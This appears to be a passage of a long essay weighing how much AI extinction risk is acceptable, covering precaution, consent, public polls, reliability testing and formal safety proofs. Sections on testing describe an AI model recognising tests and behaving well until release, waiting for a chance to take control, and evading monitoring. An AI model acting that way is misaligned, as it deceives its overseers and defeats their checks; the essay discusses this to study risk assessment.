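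This argument is limited because it depends on counting people who might never exist. On the view that only people who exist, or will exist anyway, matter morally, Bostrom estimates that each person alive would lose about 40 years of life in a sudden extinction, a loss he compares with other great tragedies such as poverty and disease. Someone with this view has to balance safety against speed, as Bostrom's 2026 paper does.

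His argument also supports a long wait but not an endless one. If people needed advanced AI to reach other galaxies, an endless ban would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would permanently lose most of its prospects.

Waiting also requires coordination. As the LessWrong commenter notes, if one company stops, another will probably build the same system. The first company's restraint would then remove little of the risk. This gives companies and governments a reason to agree on a halt, but it doesn't make the risk acceptable. Until they agree, a single company can't choose the option the argument recommends.

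The essay itself allows that waiting could be worse than extinction in one case. Some people at American AI companies fear that China would use AI to dominate the world, and the essay accepts that avoiding a permanent tyranny might justify some risk of extinction. It doesn't estimate how likely such a tyranny is, which matters because a company could use the same fear to excuse almost anything.

### When every option is dangerous

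The best-known objection to strict precaution is that it would forbid everything. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) developed this objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. He criticizes rules that regulate an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm, and that make its supporters prove it is safe. He argues that such a rule "leads in no direction at all" because regulation and inaction both create risks, and the rule therefore forbids both.

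Sunstein accepts that a small chance of disaster can justify spending money on precautions, as when people buy smoke alarms. But he thinks strict precaution seems to provide clear guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, trust nature more than technology, and forget that regulations have side effects.

Taleb and colleagues call the everyday version of this objection the "paralysis fallacy". Crossing the road might kill the pedestrian, but the harm doesn't spread to others, so their rule doesn't apply. They add that the Earth has survived trillions of small natural variations a day for three billion years. If actions as minor as scratching one's nose could end life, one would have done so by now.

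This answer works well for noses and fairly well for roads, though Häggström would point to the wrong turn in Sarajevo, whose effects did spread. But Taleb and colleagues write that some risks can count as "practically of probability zero", so their rule has a cut-off above zero.

Their answer doesn't address Sunstein's point about inaction, which is harder to rebut. Suppose an engineered pandemic could wipe out humanity and a superintelligence could prevent it. Strict precaution forbids building the AI, because it might cause extinction. But it also forbids going without the AI, because nobody can show with near-certainty that doing so is safe.

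Taleb and colleagues respond to a similar argument about famine. They compare growing modified crops to prevent hunger with playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. They generally prefer removing the cause of a danger to adding a new technology to counter it, because the technology may go wrong in unexpected ways. Applied to pandemics, this would mean controlling dangerous laboratory work before relying on an untested AI. That order seems sound, but it is only a presumption, and it would fail if the simpler measures didn't work.

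The LessWrong essay also concedes that people should continue building AI if it "convincingly" reduces the overall risk of extinction. A supporter of zero risk who grants this rejects only the AI risks that raise that overall risk, rather than every risk from AI.

### How low the limit would be

The argument for accepting no risk still supports a rule about avoidable risk. Nobody should take a risk of extinction if waiting, or a safer plan, would reduce that risk by more than it adds in other dangers. This limit is above zero because at some point further delay does more harm than good, and how far above depends on the other dangers.

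The 30-year wait for someone who wanted only to prevent extinction was based on Ord's estimate of the risks other than AI. The table adds two lower estimates of those risks. It keeps the starting AI risk at 20 percent and still assumes that research removes a tenth of the AI risk each year. If a successful superintelligence would end all the other threats, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as that tenth is larger than the yearly risk from those threats.

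| Yearly risk of extinction from other causes | AI risk at which to stop waiting | Length of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (close to Ord's estimate) | 1 in 100 | about 30 years |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | about 95 years |
| 1 in a billion (asteroids alone) | 1 in 100 million | about 160 years |

Research is even less likely to keep up that pace for a century than for three decades, and if it stalled, the risk at launch would be higher. Slower research also raises the limit, because each year of waiting achieves less.

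The LessWrong commenter considers the risk of literal extinction from anything other than AI "vanishingly small for the foreseeable future". Someone who agrees should want a limit near the bottom of the table, which is zero risk for most practical purposes. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate should stop waiting once the risk from AI falls to about 1 percent, half the risk Aaronson would accept.

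## Who may accept the risk on everyone's behalf

Even if a 1 percent risk of extinction were low enough to be worth taking, it wouldn't follow that a company may take it for everyone else. A surgeon who is certain that an operation with a 1 percent chance of death is in a patient's interest still may not operate if the patient refuses. A mountaineer may accept a far larger risk, because the life at stake is their own. HSE's limits partly reflect this difference, allowing workers ten times the yearly risk of death that they allow for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them.

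Jones, who models a planner's choice, and Bostrom both calculate what would be best for people overall, and neither requires anyone to agree to the result. Häggström points out that the impatient taxi driver in his analogy at least asks the passengers before jumping the bridge. He writes that OpenAI's Sam Altman has asked few if any of the eight billion people whose lives a new model might put at risk.

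### A veto for each person

Under informed consent, a doctor must explain a treatment's risks and alternatives, and may give it only if the patient agrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that this gives one person with no medical training the power to block a treatment that many expert physicians recommend. The arrangement works because the treatment mostly affects the person who decides.

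The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who defends Vision Zero, argued in 2006 that informed consent does not transfer to engineering projects and other decisions that affect whole groups. If everyone affected has a veto, one person can stop the project. If one person in a million objected to a new AI model, there would be 8,000 vetoes worldwide. Without a veto, the procedure isn't informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" (quoted by Häggström). Häggström adds that universal vetoes would have halted the technological progress that has made people much richer.

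Hansson also objected that nobody can say exactly who belongs to the affected group. This matters less for extinction, which would affect everyone alive. His other complaint is that consent only lets people accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should help shape it. This applies well to AI, because someone who can only accept or reject a finished superintelligence cannot ask for a slower programme or for AI that only designs drugs.

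One reply to Hansson is that vetoes could apply only to projects that might kill everyone. There are very few of those, so bridges and power stations could still go ahead. But a person with a fatal disease could say that a ban on advanced AI also puts their life at risk without their consent. If that person has a veto too, nobody is allowed to build the AI or to ban it. A rule that makes "don't build" the default could avoid this deadlock, but the person with the disease never agreed to that rule either.

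Hansson thought informed consent might still work between a company and individuals such as its customers and employees. An AI company can tell its engineers about the danger, and they can resign. But resigning doesn't protect them from extinction, so even they can't opt out of the risk.

### Asking voters

Häggström accepts Hansson's argument but still thinks that the companies need "democratically legitimate collective consent", and that they would need it even without a danger of extinction, because their plans would transform nearly every job and the rest of society. Obtaining it would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. When he wrote in August 2025, he thought neither condition was met.

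Voters still gave AI a low priority the following summer. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Candidates therefore have little reason to campaign on the risk of extinction.

Even a well-attended election might not produce a good decision. A standard defence of democracy is the Condorcet jury theorem. If 1,001 people vote independently on a factual question, the majority will be right about 90 percent of the time when each voter has a 52 percent chance of being right, but only about 10 percent of the time when each has a 48 percent chance. Nobody knows which case applies to judging the probability that AI will kill everyone, on which experts' estimates differ by a factor of a thousand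 or more.

Voters' views on such a question can also change quickly. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard, where Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that superintelligence would kill everyone. Among the 89 who answered both surveys, the median estimate of existential risk rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend and heard mainly from one speaker, though the moderator raised counterarguments. A different speaker might have lowered their estimates.

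How much risk is worth taking depends on what people value, so experts could estimate the risk while the public sets the limit. *Bounding the Black Box* proposes roughly this for AI in general. Public deliberation would set acceptable failure rates, and standards bodies would turn them into technical requirements. The paper argues that neither engineers nor companies certifying themselves can set those rates. No major jurisdiction has adopted this approach yet. However, the proposal's model is aviation's one-in-a-billion standard, which came from a consensus of experts, not from the public.

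Companies could ask people what risk is acceptable without waiting for a government. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) checked whether developers had done this, and gave one a score of zero because it found no evidence that the company had consulted the public or regulators.

The most serious objection to democratic authorisation is that many of the people at risk would have no vote. Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population. If they voted to let American companies take a 1 percent risk of extinction, they would be accepting it for the other 96 percent. An international treaty would include more people, although many of the governments signing it would not have been elected. Children and future generations couldn't vote in any case. Being outvoted in an ordinary election is also easier to accept because the losers can try to reverse the decision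 at the next one, which they couldn't do after an extinction. These objections are good reasons to require more than a bare majority, but they apply even more strongly to a decision made by a few executives.

### Sharing the benefits

In 2003, Hansson suggested instead that people may be exposed to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another every day, but nearly everyone benefits from road travel, so nobody has to ask permission for each trip.

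Advanced AI would fail this test if the risk fell on everyone and most of the gains went to AI companies' shareholders and richest customers. It would pass only if developers or governments spread the benefits, for instance by giving everyone a share of the profits or access to new medicines.

But dividing the benefits fairly doesn't make the risk small. If everyone faced the same 30 percent chance of death and received the same fortune if they survived, the arrangement would be equal, but most people would still refuse it. Hansson's condition that the system must work to each person's advantage is meant to rule out such cases, but someone has to decide what counts as an advantage. A person who cares more about humanity's survival than about living to 200 might not accept any extra risk for a longer life. The benefits would also arrive after people had taken the risk, and a company or government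 that controlled a superintelligence might break its promise to share them. Voters could reasonably make sharing a condition of their approval, but sharing can't replace that approval.

### Whether Australians want AI to be as safe as flying

If the public should set the limit, surveys are the cheapest way to find out what it would be. Researchers at the University of Queensland surveyed 933 Australians in 2025. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94 percent expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Expert assessments put the risk at least 4,000 times higher than that standard, and AI experts put it 30,000 times higher.

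Noetel's article doesn't quote the aviation question, so it isn't clear what respondents thought they were comparing. Some may have been thinking of a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, or a self-driving car that crashes, rather than the end of civilisation. Respondents also had little reason to answer that a new technology should be less safe than flying.

The article puts the risk of death in aviation at 1 in 30 million per flight and the death toll at about 150 a year. The two figures are consistent, since 4.5 billion passenger journeys at that risk would cause 150 deaths. The multiple of 4,000 seems to use the yearly figure, because 4,000 times 150 is 600,000 deaths a year, which matches Noetel's image of five Dreamliners crashing every day with about 330 people on each.

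The article reports that experts put the risk of catastrophe from AI at 2 to 12 percent by 2100, but it doesn't show how it converts their forecasts into deaths per year. Those percentages match the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament, which defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table uses the tournament's median forecasts and assumes a population of eight billion, a period of 75 years, and exactly a tenth of humanity dying in any catastrophe short of extinction.

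| Forecasters | Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Part of that chance that is extinction | Expected deaths per year | Multiple of aviation deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with strong forecasting records | 2.13% | 0.38% | 590,000 | 3,900 |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 4.2 million | 28,000 |

Both multiples are close to Noetel's, so the researchers probably reached theirs this way, or nearly so. If so, they compared yearly deaths with yearly deaths and did not use the risk per flight. But the multiples describe expected deaths from all AI catastrophes, not the chance of extinction. Extinction accounts for about two-thirds of the expected deaths in the top row and three-quarters in the bottom row.

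A comparison per flight would give a different answer. Six hundred thousand deaths a year is a risk of about 1 in 13,000 for an average person, which is 2,250 times the risk to someone who takes one flight a year but only 225 times the risk to someone who takes ten. The choice of aviation as the benchmark matters even more. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, so by the same method AI is half as dangerous as traffic. A yearly risk of 1 in 13,000 is slightly below the maximum HSE tolerates for members of the public, although the AI experts' figure, about 1 in 1,800, is well above it. Noetel is right that the experts' estimates far exceed the risk of flying, but the survey doesn't show that Australians would accept no more than 150 expected deaths a year from AI.

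The survey's other questions are more useful because they offered something in return for the risk. Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Bostrom calculates a break-even risk of about 33 percent for 20 extra years of life, so many of these people clearly don't judge the gamble by life expectancy alone.

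Eighty percent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 percent, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. On Bostrom's assumptions, the ten-year delay would leave people now alive worse off, because it would raise the chance of a good outcome by about 5 percent while more than a fifth of them would die during it. The respondents may give humanity's survival more weight than Bostrom does in his model, or they may not have thought about the cures they would miss.

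### How the choices change the answer

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence made public support one of its conditions for ending a ban, and the institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside it. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that 64 percent opposed building superhuman AI, either permanently or until someone proves it safe and controllable. The full results, in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show that 30 percent chose "never". The remaining 34 percent wanted a conditional ban like the Statement's.

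Only 5 percent wanted development "as quickly as possible". Nolan reported that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes too far, because 16 percent were willing to let companies build superhuman AI either as fast as they could or through normal business processes, and another 16 percent held views that the pollsters classed as ambiguous.

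At least 37 percent of respondents also supported two conflicting policies, since 64 percent favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI and 73 percent favoured slow, heavily regulated development. Asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, respondents most favoured international scientific organisations and national regulators. Technology companies came fourth overall, but were the first choice of people who knew least about what AI can do.

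In a later poll, support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative offered. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026. Given a choice between no regulation and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, 63 percent chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21 percent did. Yet 82 percent of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. That is also a conditional ban, but the question offered no alternative, and a voter might expect mandatory standards to achieve the same thing.

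The same thing happened in Australia. In January 2026, 69 percent preferred strict AI rules when they had two options, according to Minderoo's *Data Privacy Data Centres and Copyright*. When a third option promised a "balanced approach", support for strict rules was 36 percent.

Few polls ask people to weigh the danger against a benefit. A Public First poll for Politico did so in September 2026, during a week of news coverage about two Anthropic employees who saw a 10 percent chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years. According to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, 43 percent of Americans would let their country fall behind in AI to make the systems safer, while 37 percent would accept the risk to keep the lead. The article also reports that 48 percent supported a pause and 31 percent wanted development to continue. In a CBS News poll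 the same month, described in the network's *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

None of these American questions gives a probability, so a respondent who would "accept the risk" might be thinking of 1 in a million or 1 in 10. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, an Institute for Security and Technology survey on AI and national security, partly avoids this problem by letting respondents set their own limits. Sixty-one percent put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above the level where they would stop pushing for American leadership in AI. Most therefore thought the risk was too high, though this result doesn't show whether they were unusually cautious or unusually pessimistic.

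### When answers cost nothing

A survey respondent can demand perfect safety without giving up a medicine or paying higher taxes, so economists usually trust what people do more than what they say. For example, they estimate the value of preventing a death partly from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs.

That method doesn't work for extinction, because nobody can buy a lower risk for themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 46 percent of Americans used AI tools at least weekly. Using them doesn't mean accepting a risk of extinction, since the risk would be practically the same if any one of these people stopped.

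Pollsters could instead include a cost in the question. Jones's calculations suggest that it could be reasonable to spend 5 to 10 percent of income each year to remove a 1 percent risk of extinction. A survey could ask people whether they would pay that much, then vary the price or the risk to see when their answers change. The answers would still be hypothetical, but they would show who says they want zero risk at any price.

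The existing polls are better evidence of whether people have agreed to the risk than of how much risk they would accept, because a person can refuse without naming a limit. None of these American polls had a majority who wanted companies to carry on without new rules.

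## Whether anyone can show that a limit has been met

Suppose voters did agree on Russell's looser limit, a 1 in 100 million chance of extinction a year. Before a company released a powerful model, somebody would have to show that the model met that limit. Engineers can test a system or argue from a theory of how it works. Both methods become harder as the limit gets smaller, and harder still when a single failure would kill the testers.

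### How many tests it would take

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes a standard way to check that failures are rare. Engineers run a system many times and, if it never fails, calculate how reliable it is likely to be. If the system has a probability *p* of failing on each independent trial, its chance of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, that chance must be under 5 percent, which takes about 3/*p* trials. Claiming it with 99 percent confidence takes about 4.6/*p* trials, and *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) gives the corresponding figure of 4.61 million tests for a failure rate of 1 in a million.

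| Highest failure rate allowed | Trials without failure for 95 percent confidence | Trials without failure for 99 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 (Aaronson's limit) | 149 | 228 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in 100 million (Russell's looser limit) | 300 million | 460 million |

The second row is practical for some systems. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), assessors of the Sizewell B reactor used a target of one failure in 10,000 demands for its protection system. Engineers can test for a failure rate that low by simulating a reactor emergency tens of thousands of times.

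Nobody can run such a test for extinction. Russell's limit is yearly, so each trial would be a year in which the whole world runs with the AI system in it, and the test would take 300 million years. Even Aaronson's 2 percent limit, which covers AI as a whole, would require 149 planets that had each built advanced AI. Only one planet is available, and no more trials could follow if the first one failed.

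Aircraft makers have a milder version of this problem. A new type of airliner might make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, though Airbus A320s alone had made over 62 million flights by the time of *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). The paper suggests that the test flights can be enough, because regulators at first need confidence only in the next six months or so, when few of the new aircraft will be flying. Those months of safe flight then support confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet. AI companies can also release a model in stages and will catch many ordinary faults that way. But they replace models too often to build up a long record, and the method assumes that someone can ground the fleet after a crash.

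Companies can run millions of smaller trials inside a computer, but the formula only works if the trials are independent. If a company runs 300 million trials that cover just 1,000 kinds of situation, and the model always behaves the same way in each kind, the company has in effect run only 1,000 independent trials. Those can show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 330. Testing every possible input is feasible for some small programs but not for a chatbot, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ different ten-word prompts.

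*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what a careful assessor should conclude from tests that may be correlated. A long run without failures may not be enough to show reliability, and the assessor needs other evidence to rule out less reassuring explanations for the run. Surprisingly, a few failures can sometimes help, presumably because they make it less likely that all the successes shared one lucky cause.

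### Models that recognise tests

The correlation is worst when a system can detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the standard laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test, so repeating it gave the same false result every time. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. A model with harmful aims would also have a reason to behave well until its developers released it.

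Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts, some of whom distrusted test scores because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. For example, suppose a company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model has a dangerous aim, which would show in 1 percent of the situations that the model takes to be real. If the model never recognises a test, passing 300 tests lowers the 10 percent to about 0.5 percent. If it recognises 99 percent of them, only three of the 300 are informative, and the figure falls to 9.7 percent. If it recognises all of them, the figure stays at 10 percent however many tests it passes.

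The company also has to guess what share of the tests the model recognises as tests. It can make the tests more realistic or monitor the model in ordinary use, much as researchers caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring exhaust on the road. Monitoring is good at catching misbehaviour that happens often and does limited damage, but it is much less useful against a model that waits for one good opportunity to take control.

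### When the safety argument is wrong

If testing can't show that a risk is tiny, a developer may try to show it by theory, as physicists did for particle colliders. Michelangelo Mangano, who studied whether the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN could create a dangerous black hole, has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The paper argues that the chance of a mistake in such a calculation is much larger than the chance of disaster that the calculation produces.

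Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this objection into a formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report estimates only P(X | A), the risk of catastrophe if its argument is right. Suppose that estimate is 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1 in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times higher than the report's figure. Refining that figure to 1 in a trillion would hardly change the total, because the risk from a flawed argument would remain.

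A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff make an error in roughly 1 to 2 percent of drug doses. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 its designers had predicted. They understood the physics and knew the stakes, but had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

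The case for the safety of the RHIC collider also had a gap. Dar's group needed about 30 steps to reach its bound on the risk, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to 0.3 percent, far more than the risk the group was estimating. Five years after the collider started up, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the safety report had treated the Earth's survival as stronger evidence of safety than it is. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year, but when the collider started up, nobody knew that the mistake was harmless.

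The floor is higher for AI because people have more reason to expect a disaster if the safety argument fails. The table uses two estimates given earlier, converted to yearly rates, as the possible levels of risk if the argument is flawed.

| Chance that the safety argument is flawed | Floor if the risk is then 1 in 2,500 a year (Metaculus) | Floor if the risk is then 1 in 95 a year (Hubinger) |
|---|---|---|
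| 1 in 100 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 95,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 950,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 2.5 billion | 1 in 95 million |

Based on the Metaculus figure, a developer would need an argument with less than a 1 in 40,000 chance of being flawed to meet Russell's looser limit. No single argument about AI deserves that much trust. Two arguments might be enough, even if each had a 1 in 200 chance of being flawed, as long as their flaws were unrelated.

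Ord and colleagues recommended this remedy. They praised a study of the LHC by Mangano and Steven Giddings for arguing that any black holes would evaporate at once and, separately, that dense stars would not have lasted this long if such black holes could grow quickly. They still thought that more work was needed before anyone relied on the LHC's safety report. Unrelated arguments are harder to find for AI, because many safety arguments share an assumption, such as that the model isn't hiding what it can do.

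A common objection to such reasoning is that it would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world. That reply doesn't work for AI, because people can describe how AI might cause extinction. Ord and colleagues also accept that their own argument may be flawed, but even if it had only a 10 percent chance of being right, the 1 in a billion risk in their example would rise to about 1 in 10 million.

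The floor is much less of a problem for a loose limit. Suppose an argument has a 10 percent chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the system has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. The risk is then about 1 percent, which is below the 2 percent that Aaronson would accept.

### How far apart the experts are

Any such calculation needs an estimate of how dangerous AI would be if the safety argument failed, and experts have never agreed on one. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) thought the 2022 forecasting tournament was the best attempt so far to produce one. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, but a quarter of them put it at 0.25 percent or less and another quarter at 12 percent or more. Among people with strong forecasting records,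 a quarter put it at 1 percent or more and another quarter put it close to zero. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5 percent. When the question specified that this would happen because people could not control AI, the median was 10 percent. A specific outcome can't be more likely than a general one that includes it, so many respondents probably had no settled number in mind. Only about 15 percent of the researchers invited took part, and those who were worried may have been more likely to reply.

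The newest evidence suggests that more experts are worried, but it is hard to compare with a risk limit. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. A researcher could want that whether they put the risk at 0.5 percent or 50 percent. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Gowers notes that in some circles a 30 percent chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme view. That figure is ten times the Metaculus forecast for the rest of the century.

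Averaging the estimates doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on the kind of average. The geometric mean of 0.01 percent and 10 percent (the square root of their product) is about 0.3 percent, while the ordinary average is about 5 percent. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that ordinary averages are misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and calculates a best estimate of about 1.6 percent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI.

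Which average to use depends on why the two forecasters disagree. If one of them is right and nobody knows which, the ordinary average is appropriate. If both are making rough guesses at the same quantity, the lower average may be closer to the true value.

### Whether to use such estimates at all

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should ignore these probabilities. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. The second is to use a theory. Astronomers combine a physical theory with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond. The third is to rely on the forecaster's judgement, which other people might trust if it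 had a good record.

They then show that a forecaster's track record can't help much in judging forecasts of very rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1 percent. Telling them apart by their scores with fair confidence would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. In practice, then, scores would never reveal that a forecaster had said 1 percent when the true probability was 1 in a million.

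Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most errors are overestimates. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and one scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. But the penalty means little for extinction, since nobody would be left to apply it, and forecasters whose figures were too low would never be caught either.

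Their view has developed since then. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but expect people and organisations to adapt more slowly. They want to make resilience central to managing the risks, and to measure how close AI is to automating AI research. Most of this would be worth doing at almost any level of extinction risk, which fits their earlier advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

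The usual reply is that every decision assumes some probability, even if nobody writes it down. Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, points out in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that calling a risk "negligible" is itself a forecast. So is Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asks how large the increase would be. She also asks what range of risk estimates their preferred policies are meant to suit. This is a fair question because better cyberdefences might be enough for a 0.01 percent risk but far too little for a 10 percent risk.

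The philosopher Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, adds that people often have to rely on rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers put the rate at about 1 in 100. Two of the 135 shuttle flights ended with the loss of the shuttle and its crew. The engineers' rough estimate was far closer to that record than the managers' figure, and ignoring both figures would have meant ignoring a good warning.

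Still, the engineers had designed and tested the parts they were worried about. Nobody knows nearly as much about superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an estimate of 3 percent should not have the authority of an accident rate. Such an estimate can still guide a decision that would be the same anywhere between 0.3 and 30 percent, but it can't show that a model's risk is below a limit of 1 in 100 million.

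Both sides see more value in forecasting things that people can check. In Hickman's example, someone who puts extinction risk at 10 percent also sees an 80 percent chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, while a sceptic sees a 1 percent chance. Whether the attack happens could show which of them understands AI better, long before anyone knew who was right about extinction.

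### Turning a limit on risk into a limit on abilities

Koessler and colleagues propose a way to use a risk threshold without measuring the risk of each new AI model. A company or regulator sets the risk threshold, then builds a risk model that maps the steps from an AI system's capabilities to the harm. It uses the risk model to find the capability threshold, which is the level of capability at which the risk would cross the risk threshold. Testers then only have to check whether a new AI model has reached the capability threshold. If it has, the company must add safeguards before going ahead.

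For example, suppose a regulator lets AI add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a large biological attack. If ten groups a year attempt one, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI, the existing risk is also 1 in 10,000. The limit then allows a model to double each group's chance but no more. Researchers could give beginners a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty and see whether those who use the model succeed more than twice as often. (The figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get.)

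The difficulty in showing that a limit has been met lies in the risk model. Most current models treat the steps of an attack as independent, according to Jackson and colleagues, although a system that is good at one step is usually good at the others. If an attack has five independent steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance of success, the whole attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance. That rises to 1 in 10 if success at one step guarantees success at the rest. Risk models also cover only the scenarios that someone thought of, so their totals may be too low. Analysts can't check these models against past events, as they can with flood models, because the catastrophes they model haven't happened.

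These problems are manageable for some kinds of misuse, where testers can at least study past attacks. Loss of control has no such record, and the "attacker" would be the system being tested. Setting a capability threshold for it would involve the same kind of guess that Narayanan and Kapoor object to, though writing down the risk model would at least let other people see and dispute the guess.

Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions, but not determine them, until the estimates improve. They also warn that companies could produce artificially low estimates to stay under a threshold, and suggest having separate assessors estimate each step so that nobody can easily manipulate the overall estimate.

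### Proofs and the Compton constant

A more ambitious idea is to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, describes a system with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect everything around it. A safety specification defines which effects are unacceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof could show that the chance of harm is below a stated limit, in principle even one as low as Russell's.

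This would avoid the need for 300 million trials, but the floor would remain. Ord and colleagues divide a safety argument into its background theory, its model of the particular situation and its calculations, any of which can be wrong. A checked proof nearly eliminates mistakes in the calculations. Suppose the theory has a 99 percent chance of being adequate, the model 95 percent and the calculations 99.9 percent. The chance of a flaw is then 6.04 percent, and perfect calculations would reduce it only to 5.95 percent. At Castle Bravo the error was in the model, so a proof based on that model would have confirmed the wrong yield.

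Proofs are therefore most promising for AI with a narrow job, such as controlling part of a power grid, because engineers can describe its surroundings fairly completely. The world model for a general assistant would have to include the people it talks to and what they might do with its advice, and nobody knows how to write such a model that is accurate to 1 part in 100 million.

Under Tegmark's "Compton constant" proposal, companies would only have to publish their own estimate of the chance of losing control. Tegmark hopes that if several companies got similar results, governments would agree on common rules. His own estimate was about 90 percent. In a related 2025 paper, he and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured how well weaker AI models could supervise stronger ones in four games, including one about spotting hidden flaws in code. When the stronger model's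 lead was equivalent to that of a chess player who would score about 91 percent against a weaker opponent, the supervisor succeeded between 9 and 52 percent of the time, depending on the game.

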